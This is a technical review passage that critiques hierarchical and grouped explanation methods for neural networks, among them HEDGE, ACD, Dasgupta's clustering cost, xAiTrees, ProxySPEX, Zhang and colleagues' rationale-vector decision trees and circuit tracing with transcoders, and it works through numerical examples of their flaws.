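Chen and colleagues describe this as splitting at the weakest interaction, but their formula takes the minimum of a signed number, so a strongly negative interaction counts as weaker than no interaction. Negative values are likely when two parts of a text support the same class, because HEDGE works with probabilities, which cannot rise above 1. Suppose that a blank text gives "negative" a probability of 0.5, each half of a review gives it 0.95, and the whole review gives it 0.99. The interaction of the halves is

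$$0.99 - 0.95 - 0.95 + 0.5 = -0.41$$

HEDGE would separate these halves before splitting off a final word that had no effect, because that word's interaction with the rest is 0.

Chen and colleagues also tried merging from below, but it performed worse. They explain that the bottom of a tree contains more units than the top, which makes the interaction scores there less accurate, and that the errors accumulate as merging continues. They give the example of an LSTM processing "a waste of good performance". Merging from below joined "waste" and "good" only at the last step, while splitting from above produced "waste of good" as an intermediate group.

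This explanation is partly correct. HEDGE's first cut produces only two spans, with no context to approximate, so four runs of the network give the exact interaction. A method that starts from five separate words has to score each pair in the context of the other three, and HEDGE's approximation includes only two neighbours. But a method that splits can't undo its errors any more than one that merges. If the first cut falls between "waste" and "of", no later span can contain both "waste" and "good".

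The example is weak evidence in any case. Five words allow 14 trees that join neighbours, and 4 of those contain "waste of good", so a tree picked at random would have a 29% chance of including it. Chen and colleagues did not measure the scoring errors they blame, although they easily could have for this phrase. There are only 32 ways to delete words from it, so 32 runs of the network would give the exact interaction for every merge and cut.

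Their larger comparison, between HEDGE and ACD, doesn't isolate the effect of the direction in which the tree is built either, because the two methods also score groups differently. Chen and colleagues took the most important span from each tree, scattered its words at random through the rest of the text, and measured how far the predicted probability fell, averaging over 100 shuffles. For an LSTM, it fell by 0.020 with HEDGE and 0.015 with ACD on single sentences from film reviews, and by 0.050 and 0.038 on full reviews. Span length may also have affected these results, since scattering a longer span disrupts a text more. Chen and colleagues limited spans to five words in their user study but mention no such limit for this test.

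They also report deletion tests, in which they remove the highest-scoring words and measure how far the prediction falls. These tests don't evaluate the tree. HEDGE scores each word by the network's output for that word alone, so a version that split the text at random would get exactly the same results.

Both methods join only neighbours. In "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable", the words "bad" and "enjoyable" can share a group only if "but the movie" is in it too.

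### A cost for the whole tree

Singh and colleagues describe ACD's hierarchy as optimised to identify predictive clusters, but the algorithm, like HEDGE's, is greedy and only ever picks the best next step. Neither ACD nor HEDGE defines a quantity that the finished tree maximises or minimises. Most hierarchical clustering has this gap. Dasgupta (2015), in *A cost function for similarity-based hierarchical clustering*, observes that the standard methods are "specified procedurally" and that for many of them it is hard to imagine what the objective might be. He proposes to give every tree $T$ a cost:

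$$\mathrm{cost}(T) = \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\,\bigl|\mathrm{leaves}(T[i \vee j])\bigr|$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the similarity of items $i$ and $j$, and the other factor is the number of items in the smallest group that contains both. A tree has a low cost if it puts similar items together in small groups.

The cost behaves sensibly in simple cases. If the items fall into unrelated sets, the lowest-cost tree separates those sets first. If all pairs have a similarity of 1, every tree has the same cost, $(n^3 - n)/3$. In *Hierarchical Clustering*, Cohen-Addad, Kanade and colleagues (2017) call a cost function good if, whenever the similarities come from a true tree, that tree has the lowest cost. Dasgupta's cost meets this condition. One of their examples is evolution, where an ancestral tree produced the similarities between species. Nobody knows of a corresponding tree behind a network's prediction,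 so there is nothing comparable to recover.

To apply the cost to "not very good", we need a similarity for each pair of words, which Dasgupta requires to be positive. The interaction is the obvious candidate, but it can be negative. With build-up scores, the interaction is 0 for "not" and "very", 2 for "very" and "good", and −3 for "not" and "good". With occlusion scores, the values are 3, 1 and 6, in the same order. The table shows each tree's cost.

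| Tree | Build-up, signs kept | Build-up, absolute values | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| [not [very good]] | −5 | 13 | 29 |
| [[not very] good] | −3 | 15 | 27 |
| [very [not good]] | 0 | 12 | 24 |

The best tree under both absolute values and occlusion is [very [not good]]. ACD and HEDGE cannot build it because they group only adjacent words, and "not" and "good" are not adjacent. Of the two trees that respect word order, [not [very good]] is better under build-up and [[not very] good] is better under occlusion. The cost compares trees only for a given set of weights, so we cannot use it to tell which scoring rule describes the network better.

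The cost can also introduce structure that is not in the similarities. Suppose a method considers only neighbouring words and all neighbours are equally similar. For eight words, a balanced tree costs 24 and a tree that adds one word at a time costs 35, so the cost favours the balanced tree even though no part of the text is more closely connected than any other.

Dasgupta proved that finding the tree that minimizes his cost function is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. Some greedy methods do have guarantees. According to *A Revenue Function for Comparison-Based Hierarchical Clustering* (2022), average linkage, which merges the two groups with the highest average similarity, always achieves at least a third of the best possible "revenue", a quantity that rises as Dasgupta's cost falls. The guarantee holds only if no similarity is negative, and it doesn't cover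 ACD or HEDGE, which score whole groups instead of averaging over pairs.

Trees that join only neighbours are much easier to optimise. A twenty-word sentence has only 1,330 ways to split one of its phrases in two. A program is guaranteed to find the tree that minimises the objective if it solves the shortest phrases first and reuses those results for longer ones. ACD and HEDGE would not need greedy search if they had an objective of this kind.

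Even the optimal tree need not be a faithful explanation, because the objective depends only on pairs of words. A second network could give the same outputs as the first for every single word and every pair, but output 0 instead of −3 for "not very good". Its build-up interactions and optimal tree would be identical to the first network's, even though the two networks disagree about the prediction that the tree is supposed to explain.

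Fidelity can be part of a tree's objective if every node makes predictions. Ramamurthy, Vinzamuri and colleagues (2020), in *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations*, build a tree whose leaves are whole examples, each with its own LIME-style linear proxy $\theta_i$. They minimise

$$\sum_{i}\Bigl[\sum_{z \in \mathcal{N}_i} \psi(x_i, z)\bigl(f(z) - g(z)^{\top}\theta_i\bigr)^2 + \alpha_i\lVert\theta_i\rVert_1\Bigr] + \beta \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\lVert\theta_i - \theta_j\rVert_2$$

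The squared term is LIME's loss, with $\psi$ as the similarity weight and $\mathcal{N}_i$ as the example's neighbourhood. The function $g$ can transform individual features, and the term with $\alpha_i$ keeps each proxy sparse. The last term pulls the proxies of different examples together. At $\beta = 0$ every example keeps its own proxy, and as $\beta$ grows the proxies merge until one covers the whole dataset. Ramamurthy and colleagues compare this with a simpler procedure that computes the LIME explanations and then clusters them. That procedure also produces a tree, but it doesn't check the merged explanations against the network.

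### Hierarchies chosen before scoring

Some methods take the hierarchy from elsewhere and use the network only to score the groups in that hierarchy. Chen and colleagues mention two examples. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) compute interactions based on Shapley values along a given tree, and Chen and Jordan (2019) use a sentence's linguistic structure to capture contributions beyond those of single words.

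The Owen value, from game theory, shows how a given hierarchy affects the scores. A word's Shapley value is the change in output when the word is added, averaged over all orders of adding the words. The Owen value averages only over orders that keep each group together. The results for "not very good" are as follows.

| Word | Shapley value | Owen value, [not [very good]] | Owen value, [[not very] good] |
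|---|---|---|---|
| not | −3.5 | −4 | −3.25 |
| very | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| good | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 |

Each column adds up to the output of −3, but the contribution of "good" is either 0.75 or 0, depending on a tree that someone chose without using the network. If that tree comes from grammar, its shape describes the structure of the sentence, so it cannot show how the network combined the words.

The image method xAiTrees, which Rodrigues, Boutry and Najman (2026) present in *Explaining with Trees*, also fixes the hierarchy first. *Reasoning with trees* (2024), an earlier version of the work, describes four steps. First, a segmentation algorithm merges pixels into progressively larger regions, guided either by the image's visible edges or by a map of how much each pixel influences the network. Second, the method covers each sufficiently large region and records the effect on the output. Third,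 it finds regions whose scores stand out from those of their parents and children, and measures how much they stand out, which is called persistence. Finally, it adds up the persistence values along each branch and displays the regions above a chosen threshold.

If the segmentation uses edges in the photograph, two networks given the same photograph get the same hierarchy, however differently they process it. Using the influence map makes the hierarchy depend on the network, but pixels with similar influence don't necessarily interact.

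Adding up the scores in the last step relies on an assumption about how the network should behave. Rodrigues and colleagues give the example of a dog classifier and a photograph of a dog with its owner. Persistence alone might highlight both pairs of eyes, which they regard as misleading because only the dog's eyes should matter to an unbiased model. Adding the score of the surrounding face ranks the dog's eyes above the owner's. If a faulty network responded to the owner's eyes, this step would make the fault harder to see.

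The 2024 version tests the explanations by covering the highlighted regions and counting how often the predicted class changes. On cat and dog photographs classified by the network VGG-16, covering the regions from the best version of xAiTrees changed the class of 63% of images, compared with 7% for LIME. When only the highlighted regions remained visible, the class changed in 4% of images for xAiTrees and 16% for LIME. The advantage was smaller on CIFAR-10's tiny images, where covering the regions changed 49% of VGG-16's predictions for xAiTrees and 31% for LIME.

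These comparisons don't hold the size of the covered area constant, and covering more of a picture changes more predictions. Rodrigues and colleagues therefore divide the change in output by the number of covered pixels. On the cat and dog photographs with VGG-16, the version that changed 63% of predictions had less effect per pixel than LIME, and about a fifth as much as sliding a mask over the picture. A different version of xAiTrees had the highest average effect per pixel, but its standard deviation was seven times the average, so a few images probably account for much of that average. The researchers also chose the best-performing of the several settings they tried, which tends to make results look better than they would on new data.

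### Hierarchical interactions in language models

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, use "hierarchical" in a different sense. They mean that when a large set of features interacts, its smaller subsets usually interact too. They measure the interaction of a set $T$ by its Fourier coefficient,

$$F(T) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{S \subseteq N} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, v(S)$$

where $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are present. For a pair, the formula compares inputs that contain both features or neither with inputs that contain exactly one, averaging over all states of the other features.

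To test for hierarchy, Butler and colleagues took 20 examples each from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task and estimated the interactions with an earlier method, *SPEX* (2025), which can handle more than 1,000 features. For each of the largest interactions, they removed one feature at a time and checked whether the remaining set was also among the largest. On average, more than 80% of the remaining sets were. The networks were DistilBERT and CLIP, both small by current standards. The result is direct evidence about these two networks, but Butler and colleagues state it for large language models in general.

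ProxySPEX uses this regularity to save computation. Like the method of Thies and colleagues, it fits an ensemble of decision trees to the network's outputs on randomly masked texts. These trees are good at finding interactions that build on smaller ones. ProxySPEX then extracts the trees' Fourier coefficients and keeps the largest. About 200 are enough to match the accuracy of the full set.

Butler and colleagues measure the proxy's fidelity as the share of the variation in the network's output that it reproduces on new masks. Across four datasets, two of which used Llama models with 8 billion parameters, ProxySPEX was roughly 15% to 25% more faithful than a sparse linear proxy. It matched SPEX with about a tenth of the runs, but a 256-word review still takes 16,384 runs at the largest setting. The masks remove about half the words on average, so the fidelity score mostly measures how well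 the proxy predicts the network's output on heavily damaged texts, not on slightly changed ones.

"Not very good" is short enough to work out all the coefficients by hand. The largest are for "not" alone (13/8) and the pair "not, good" (−9/8), and no other exceeds 3/8 in size. A proxy with only those two terms and a constant reproduces 90% of the variation across the eight deletion patterns, and it predicts −2.9 for the full phrase, where the network outputs −3. A tree that merges only neighbouring words cannot show the pair "not, good". Removing that restriction would help only partly, because "not, good" and "very, good" overlap and no tree can contain both. A ProxySPEX explanation can include overlapping subsets like these, so the evidence for hierarchical interactions does not show that a clustering tree can represent them.

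ProxySPEX has trouble when a large set of features interacts but its subsets don't. Its decision trees performed worse in simulations with such functions, and Butler and colleagues warn that the interactions may misrepresent the network in these cases. They also concede that interactions are harder to read than scores for single features. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) makes the same criticism of SPEX, which it applied to questions that require combining facts from several documents. SPEX tests directly whether the network combines those facts, but complex interactions between words are still hard for researchers to interpret. A clustering tree is easier to read partly because it leaves out every group that overlaps with one it has already formed.

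## Trees built from the neurons behind a prediction

Zhang and colleagues build their tree from activity inside an image network. Each leaf is a training image, represented by a list of weights called the rationale vector, which records how strongly each of the network's filters counts towards the output. The hierarchy groups images with similar vectors. Hada and colleagues describe both this tree and the tree of Singh and colleagues as a clustering "over the neurons or input features". That fits the tree of Singh and colleagues, whose leaves are input features, but the tree of Zhang and colleagues groups images, not neurons. Hada and colleagues are right, though, that Zhang and colleagues' tree isn't a decision tree in the usual sense, despite its name.

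### Training filters to respond to object parts

The convolutional layers of an image network consist of filters. Each filter scans the picture for some pattern and produces a map of where it responds. In an ordinary network, a filter near the top may respond to both the head and the legs of a cat, so a reader learns little from hearing that this filter contributed 2% of the score. Zhang and colleagues therefore modify the network before explaining it, with a method that Zhang, Wu and Zhu proposed in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017). It adds a loss for each filter $f$ during training:

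$$\mathrm{Loss}_f = -\mathrm{MI}(X_f; P)$$

Here $X_f$ is the set of maps that the filter produces for the training images, and $P$ is the set of possible locations of an object part, including "absent". The mutual information, MI, measures how much knowing the map reduces uncertainty about the part's location. The loss is low if the map has a single peak for images of one category and is blank for all others. Training with this loss requires no part labels. The modified network also masks each map to suppress responses far from the peak.

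Zhang, Wu and Zhu checked the result by comparing hand-drawn outlines of animal parts with the regions where filters respond. In the modified VGG-16, the average filter matched its best-fitting part in 77% of pictures, compared with 49.5% in the ordinary network. The test is lenient, because two regions of equal size count as a match if they share just over a third of their area. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification*, add that a learned part may have no name, for instance if it covers the joint between two parts, and that the filters usually responded to animals' heads. A follow-up, *Interpretable Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, criticises the earlier filters for representing only parts in "ball-like areas".

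The modification also makes the network less accurate at the task used in the tree experiments, telling one animal category from random images. On the ILSVRC animal-part data, which cover 30 categories, VGG-16's accuracy fell from 98.6% to 96.7%, so its error rate more than doubled. Zhang and colleagues report the same 96.7% for the network in their tree experiments. Their tree explains the modified network, which is itself only an approximation of the original VGG-16.

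The loss doesn't work with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Residual networks and transformers depend on them, so the experiments cover only AlexNet and three VGG networks. Local proxies of language models generally group pieces of text instead.

### A linear formula for one image

Let $y$ be the network's score for the category before it becomes a probability, and let $x^{(h,w,d)}$ be the response of filter $d$ at position $(h,w)$ in the top convolutional layer. The layers above consist of weighted sums and ReLUs. For a given image, every ReLU is either on or off, and once this pattern is fixed the remaining calculation is linear:

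$$y = \sum_{h,w,d} g^{(h,w,d)}\, x^{(h,w,d)} + b$$

The weight $g^{(h,w,d)}$ is the gradient, the rate at which $y$ changes with that response, and the intercept $b$ is the rest of $y$. This step is exact. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) restates the general theorem that a ReLU network is exactly a linear function plus a constant within each region of its inputs. The formula stays exact for other images only if no ReLU switches on or off.

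A second approximation comes from reducing each filter's map to one number:

$$\mathbf{x}^{(d)} = \Bigl(\sum_{h,w} x^{(h,w,d)}\Bigr) \Big/ s_d, \qquad \mathbf{g}^{(d)} = s_d \cdot \operatorname*{mean}_{h,w}\; g^{(h,w,d)}$$

The mean runs over all positions in the filter's map, and $s_d$, the filter's average response, puts all filters on a similar scale. VGG-16 has 512 filters in this layer, so its rationale vector $\mathbf{g}$ has 512 entries.

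Zhang and colleagues justify this step by noting that each filter has only one peak. But with a single peak, only the gradient at the peak affects the filter's contribution, while the formula averages the gradient over the whole map. Suppose a map has a response of 4 at one position and 0 at the other three. If the gradient is 0.5 at the peak and −0.1 elsewhere, the filter contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2. The average gradient is 0.05, so the reduced formula gives 4 × 0.05 = 0.2.

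They then divide $\mathbf{g}$, $y$ and $b$ by the length of $\mathbf{g}$, "without loss of generality", so that $\mathbf{g}$ has length 1. This preserves the sign of each score but can change how scores compare between images. For example, two images that both score 10, with gradients of length 2 and 5, end up with scores of 5 and 2.

The contributions shown to a reader are the products of weights and responses. They leave out $b$, so they can omit a large part of the prediction. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) shows that the gradient of a ReLU network is not enough to recover its output, because the constants added at each neuron also contribute. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that a network using only this bias term correctly classified more than 30% of the test images on CIFAR-100, which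 has 100 classes. VGG-16 may be less affected. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (Grabska-Barwińska, 2020) reports that setting all its biases to zero reduced accuracy by no more than 1%. But Zhang and colleagues retrained the layers above the filters, so this result may not apply to their version.

### Merging images into decision modes

Zhang and colleagues build a separate tree for each category. Every training image of the category starts as a leaf attached directly to the root, with its own rationale vector and intercept. The algorithm then repeatedly merges two of the root's children into a new node, which takes their place under the root.

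A merged node represents what Zhang and colleagues call a decision mode, a way of reaching the prediction that several images share. Its formula is

$$h(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{x} + b, \qquad \mathbf{w} = \boldsymbol{\alpha} \circ \bar{\mathbf{g}}$$

The vector $\bar{\mathbf{g}}$ has length 1 and points in the average direction of the images' rationale vectors. Each entry of $\boldsymbol{\alpha}$ is 1 or 0 and keeps or drops one filter, and $\circ$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. For a node with $n$ images, the algorithm chooses $\boldsymbol{\alpha}$ and $b$ to minimise

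$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\bigl(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{x}_i + b - y_i\bigr)^2 + \lambda\lVert\boldsymbol{\alpha}\rVert_1$$

where the last term penalises the number of filters kept. This is a third approximation, because one set of weights now stands in for many images' own weights.

The comparison between images uses only $\mathbf{g}$, so it ignores how strongly each filter responded, although Zhang and colleagues define a rationale as the parts that are active and contribute. In an example from *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017), two investments grow into a capital of $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, with $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second. The gradient is larger for the second investment, but the first produces $105,000 of the total and the second only $10,000. Likewise, a picture dominated by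 a bird's head and one dominated by its wings can have identical rationale vectors if the same ReLUs are active in both. The tree would assign both pictures to the same mode, even though different parts produced most of the score.

To choose which nodes to merge, the algorithm uses an objective for the whole tree. In logarithms, it is

$$\log E = \sum_{i \in \Omega^+}\bigl[\log P(\mathbf{x}_i) - \log Q(\mathbf{x}_i)\bigr] - \beta\,|V|, \qquad P(\mathbf{x}_i) = \frac{u_i}{\sum_{j \in \Omega} u_j}, \qquad u_i = \exp\bigl(\gamma\, \hat{h}(\mathbf{x}_i)\bigr)$$

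Here $\Omega^+$ is the set of training images in the category, $\Omega$ is the set of all training images, and $\hat{h}(\mathbf{x}_i)$ is the score from the best-fitting node directly under the root. $P$ is high when the current tree scores an image of the category above the rest, and $Q$ is the same quantity for the initial tree. $|V|$ is the number of nodes directly under the root, and $\gamma$ sets the scale of the scores. With $\beta = 1$, as in the experiments, each merge gains 1 by removing a node, so the merge is worthwhile if it lowers the sum by less than 1.

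At each step, the algorithm merges the pair with the largest gain per image, stopping when no merge increases $\log E$. This greedy search adds a fourth approximation. For VGG-16 on the ILSVRC animals, it left an average of 4.8 modes directly under the root.

To explain a new image, the user runs the network and computes the image's rationale vector. Starting at the root, the procedure moves to the child whose weights point in the direction most similar to that vector, and it can continue down to a leaf. Unlike an ordinary decision tree or the sparse oblique trees of Hada and colleagues, this tree needs the network's gradient to choose a branch.

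Multiplying the chosen node's weights by the image's filter responses gives each filter's contribution. A hand-made table assigns each filter to one part, and adding up the contributions within each part gives totals such as "head" or "tail". This assignment is a fifth approximation. The only parts for the CUB200-2011 bird photographs are the breast, forehead, nape and tail, so a filter that responds to a wing has to count towards one of these.

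### What the objective rewards

This explicit objective mostly rewards classification, meaning how well a few formulas separate one category from other images according to the true labels. It doesn't include the network's own score $y_i$. If the network gives a difficult cat picture a low score, a merge that raises the tree's score for that picture increases $E$, even though the tree then matches the network less closely.

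The algorithm uses the network's behaviour when it fits each node. The average direction $\bar{\mathbf{g}}$ comes from the images' gradients, and the squared error pulls the node's scores towards the network's. But neither the squared error nor $E$ penalises a node for crediting the wrong filters. The algorithm will drop an important filter and raise the intercept if that improves the fit to the scores. *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning* says the tree is not meant to classify, so discrimination is an odd choice of main term.

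The objective also affects which cases the tree covers. The tree contains only decision modes found in training images of one category, so it has no leaf for an image from outside that category, even one that the network wrongly assigns to it. *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree* (2022) repeats the claim that the algorithm derives all possible decision modes of the network, which is too broad.

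### Similar scores from different rationales

The table shows the results for VGG-16 on the ILSVRC animals. Layer 2 is directly under the root. To test a deeper layer, Zhang and colleagues removed everything between it and the root.

| Layer of the tree | Nodes | Accuracy | Prediction error | Match to the image's own contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.8 | 94.4% | 0.052 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 31.6 | 89.0% | 0.064 | 0.30 |
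| 10 | 69.1 | 88.7% | 0.063 | 0.36 |
| 50 | 236.5 | 88.6% | 0.049 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 402.1 | 88.7% | 0.034 | 0.65 |
| Leaves | one per image | 87.8% | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The results at the leaves are perfect because of how the leaves are built. A leaf's weights are the image's own gradient, so comparing them with that gradient must give a match of 1. Its intercept is set to make the formula equal the network's score, so the prediction error must be 0. These results hold only for images that have a leaf. For a new image, the method would have to use the formula of the most similar training image.

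That borrowing probably explains why accuracy is lowest at the leaves. There, a picture of something else is scored with a formula fitted to one picture of the animal, with an intercept chosen to reproduce that picture's score. Zhang and colleagues similarly explain that the method looks for modes common to the category and ignores negative images.

The accuracy column measures agreement with the true labels, not with the network. If the network is wrong on 3.3% of images and the tree's second layer on 5.6%, they could disagree on anywhere from 2.3% to 8.9% of images. For VGG-M on the Pascal VOC animals, the second layer was more accurate than the network (95.7% compared with 94.2%), so the tree gave a different answer from the network on at least 1.5% of images.

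The prediction error is the average difference between the tree's scores and the network's scores on images of the category. The published paper divides this difference by the range of scores over all training images, while the preprint by Zhang and colleagues divides it by the highest score. Both versions report the same numbers, so it is unclear which scale they use.

Even on the published definition, 0.052 may be unimpressive. Suppose the network's scores are spread evenly between 8 and 12 for pictures of the category and fall as low as −10 for other pictures. A formula that always returned 10 would be off by 1 on average for pictures of the category. Dividing by the range of 22 gives an error of 0.045, which is lower than 0.052. These scores are invented, but Zhang and colleagues don't compare their result with that of a constant.

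The last column compares filter contributions. Let $t^{(d)}$ be filter $d$'s contribution according to the image's own gradient, and let $\hat{\rho}^{(d)}$ be the size of its contribution according to the node, or 0 if the two have opposite signs. The match is the smaller of $\hat{\rho}^{(d)}$ and $|t^{(d)}|$ divided by the larger. The match is only 0.23 for the nodes directly under the root, so their filter contributions are very different from those given by the image's own gradient.

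Two formulas can give the same score from different contributions because each score combines 512 contributions into a single number. Suppose that four filters contribute 3, 1, −1 and 1 to an image's score, with no intercept, so the score is 4. A node that assigns them 1, 1, 0 and 0, with an intercept of 2, also gives 4. The prediction error is zero, but the match is one third. The fitting procedure makes this kind of substitution more likely because the filters and the intercept are selected to reproduce scores, after averaging the weights of what may be a large share of the category's images.

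A low match could also be less serious than it looks. Zhang and colleagues write the ratio for one filter and don't specify how they combine the filters. If they average the ratios, every filter that the node drops counts as a complete mismatch, however little it contributed. If they add up the contributions before dividing, filters that contribute little hardly affect the result, and 0.23 means that the node misattributes most of the filters' contributions. They concede that the nodes leave out "insignificant" filters, but the match alone doesn't show whether that accounts for the gap.

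In the second layer, the match was between 0.33 and 0.47 for AlexNet, VGG-M and VGG-S, compared with 0.21 for VGG-16 on the bird photographs. The match for VGG-16 reached only 0.37 in the hundredth layer, where the tree had 430 nodes.

Zhang and colleagues recommend the nodes near the root because these are compact, and they use the second layer for their charts of how much each part contributes. They also argue that because their tree uses gradients, it reflects the network "more directly and strictly" than trees trained to copy the network's outputs. That is true of the leaves, but the tree matches the network least closely in the layer they recommend.

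### Two definitions of the true contribution

The match uses the method's own gradient as the ground truth, so it measures how much information merging loses, but not whether the gradient described the network well. Zhang and colleagues use a different ground truth in a second test. They set the responses of all filters for one part to zero and measure how far the network's score falls. This is occlusion applied to filters inside the network instead of to parts of the picture.

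The two ground truths can disagree even when the linear formula is exact. Take the function with four inputs used earlier,

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1) + \bigl[x_3 + x_4 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 + x_4 - 1)\bigr]$$

and suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the responses of two head filters, while $x_3$ and $x_4$ come from two wing filters. When all four equal 1, both ReLUs are active, and the function simplifies to $x_1 + x_2$. The score is 2.

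| Filters | Gradient times response | Fall in score when removed |
|---|---|---|
| One head filter | 1 | 1 |
| One wing filter | 0 | 0 |
| Both head filters | 2 | 1 |
| Both wing filters | 0 | 1 |

The gradient attributes the whole score to the head and none to the wings, but removing the filters shows that the score depends equally on both. The wings' contribution is missing from the gradient because it is constant near this image. It is part of the intercept instead, where a −1 from the head's half of the function cancels it.

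Ancona and colleagues prove that multiplying the gradient by the input gives the same result as removing features, for groups of every size, only if the model behaves linearly. The effect of removing one feature depends on the average gradient as the feature goes from its actual value to zero, while the method of Zhang and colleagues uses only the gradient at the actual value. Removing several features together also includes the effects of their interactions, and these matter here because a part usually has several filters.

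Zhang and colleagues report errors from the removal test on the bird photographs as fractions of the network's average score. In the second layer, the errors were 0.028 for the breast, 0.013 for the nape, 0.005 for the tail and 0.004 for the forehead, an average of 0.013. The average fell to 0.009 in the hundredth layer.

These errors are fractions of the whole score, so even a small error can be large relative to one part's contribution. If the tail accounted for 0.5% of the score, an explanation that gave it no credit would have an error of 0.005. Zhang and colleagues don't list the true contributions next to the errors. As written, their formula also averages signed differences, so an overestimate for one bird can cancel an underestimate for another.

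The removal results stop at the hundredth layer and don't include the leaves. Nothing has been merged at a leaf, so any error there would come from the linear formula, the reduction of each map to one number, or both. The removal test could have measured that error, which the match can't show because it is always 1.00 at a leaf.

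## Grouped features in local proxies of language models

Zhang and colleagues retrained an image network so that people could name its filters more easily. Researchers who study language models more often leave the network unchanged and train a second set of units to imitate parts of it. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, takes this approach. For a single prompt (the instance), the method produces a graph of the units that led to the network's next word. People then sort those units into groups called supernodes, which resemble the groups in a clustering tree but form only one level.

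### The local replacement model

A transformer's attention layers move information between positions in the text, and its feed-forward layers process each position separately. Ameisen and colleagues replace the neurons of the feed-forward layers with learned units called features. Unlike the words and pixels that LIME scores, these features are inside the model. A cross-layer transcoder computes them as follows:

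$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\bigl(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\bigr), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the network's internal state at layer $\ell$, and $a^{\ell}$ holds the activations of that layer's features. JumpReLU sets an activation to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. The sum $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ estimates the feed-forward layer's true output $y^{\ell}$, and a feature can contribute to the estimate at its own layer and at every later one. Training penalises the squared error of the estimate and the activity of the features, so only a few features are active at once. In the largest transcoder for an 18-layer research network, 88 of 10 million features were active on average for each token (a word or piece of a word).

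When these estimates replaced the feed-forward layers, the transcoder produced the same next token as the network for 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts that the network had answered correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the figure doesn't measure agreement on ordinary text.

Half is too low for explaining a particular prediction, so they build a local replacement model for each prompt. They freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on the others, and the factors that the network uses to rescale its internal state. They also add an error term at each layer and position:

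$$y^{\ell} = \hat{y}^{\ell} + e^{\ell}$$

The term $e^{\ell}$ is the transcoder's error on this prompt, which then stays constant. This correction preserves the original feed-forward outputs, as the interpretability company Goodfire explains in *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*.

The local replacement model is therefore guaranteed to give exactly the same output as the network, just as the leaves of Zhang and colleagues' tree are guaranteed to have zero error. Even a transcoder with no features would match the network, because the error terms would then contain the feed-forward layers' entire output. Ameisen and colleagues compare their model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and can diverge from it elsewhere.

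### From a graph to supernodes

One of their examples is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer network completes with "DAG". The graph has four kinds of nodes: the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible output tokens. An edge from node $s$ to node $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the rate at which the input to $t$ changes with it. Freezing the attention patterns makes these effects linear, so the edges into a feature add up to its total input.

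Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. A pruning program estimates each node's influence on the output through all the paths that connect them, and keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the total. It then prunes the edges in a similar way. People choose the thresholds for both steps. Pruning typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges.

Researchers do the remaining steps by hand. They label each feature by reading texts that activate it and looking at which tokens it promotes. They sometimes start from automatic labels but have generally found human ones more reliable. Then they group the features. For example, three features respond to "digital" in different contexts and with different capitalisation. The researchers combine them into a "Digital" supernode because all three promote the same later nodes, and for this prompt it matters only that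 the word starts with D.

In the finished diagram, the supernodes for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each lead to features that promote the word's first letter in the right position, and those features lead to a supernode labelled "say DAG". "National" has little influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect it mainly affects the attention patterns, which the graph does not explain.

The researchers have no single rule for grouping features. Depending on the claim they want to make about the mechanism, they group features that are active in similar contexts, have similar connections, or have similar effects on the output. They tried clustering features automatically by their output weights and by their connections in the graph, but neither method produced all the groups they needed. Their own interpretation helps determine the groups, whereas in ACD a rule forms the groups and a reader then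 interprets them.

Ameisen and colleagues do not measure whether their supernodes are coherent, and leave readers to judge this. They also do not measure how much of the prediction the simplified diagrams explain, because the diagrams deliberately leave out features that are necessary but uninteresting, such as features that only detect a maths question in an arithmetic problem.

### Completeness and replacement scores

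Ameisen and colleagues do score the underlying graph. Their two scores measure how much of it runs through features instead of unexplained error terms. They take the absolute value of every edge weight and rescale the weights so that each node's inputs sum to 1. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, then

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

gives the total strength of all paths between any two nodes. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that goes all the way back to the prompt's tokens:

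$$R = \sum_{e} B_{t,e}$$

where $t$ is the output and $e$ runs over the tokens. The rest of the influence starts at error terms. The completeness score considers each node's immediate inputs:

$$C = \frac{\sum_n u_n (1 - \varepsilon_n)}{\sum_n u_n}$$

where $\varepsilon_n$ is the share of node $n$'s input that comes from error terms, and $u_n$ is the node's influence on the output. The sums cover only nodes that have inputs, including the output itself.

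Suppose a token activates a feature, which activates a second feature, which promotes the output, and error terms supply 20% of the input at each of the three steps. The completeness score is 0.8 because every node gets 80% of its input from known sources. The replacement score is 0.8³, or about 0.51, because errors accumulate along the path.

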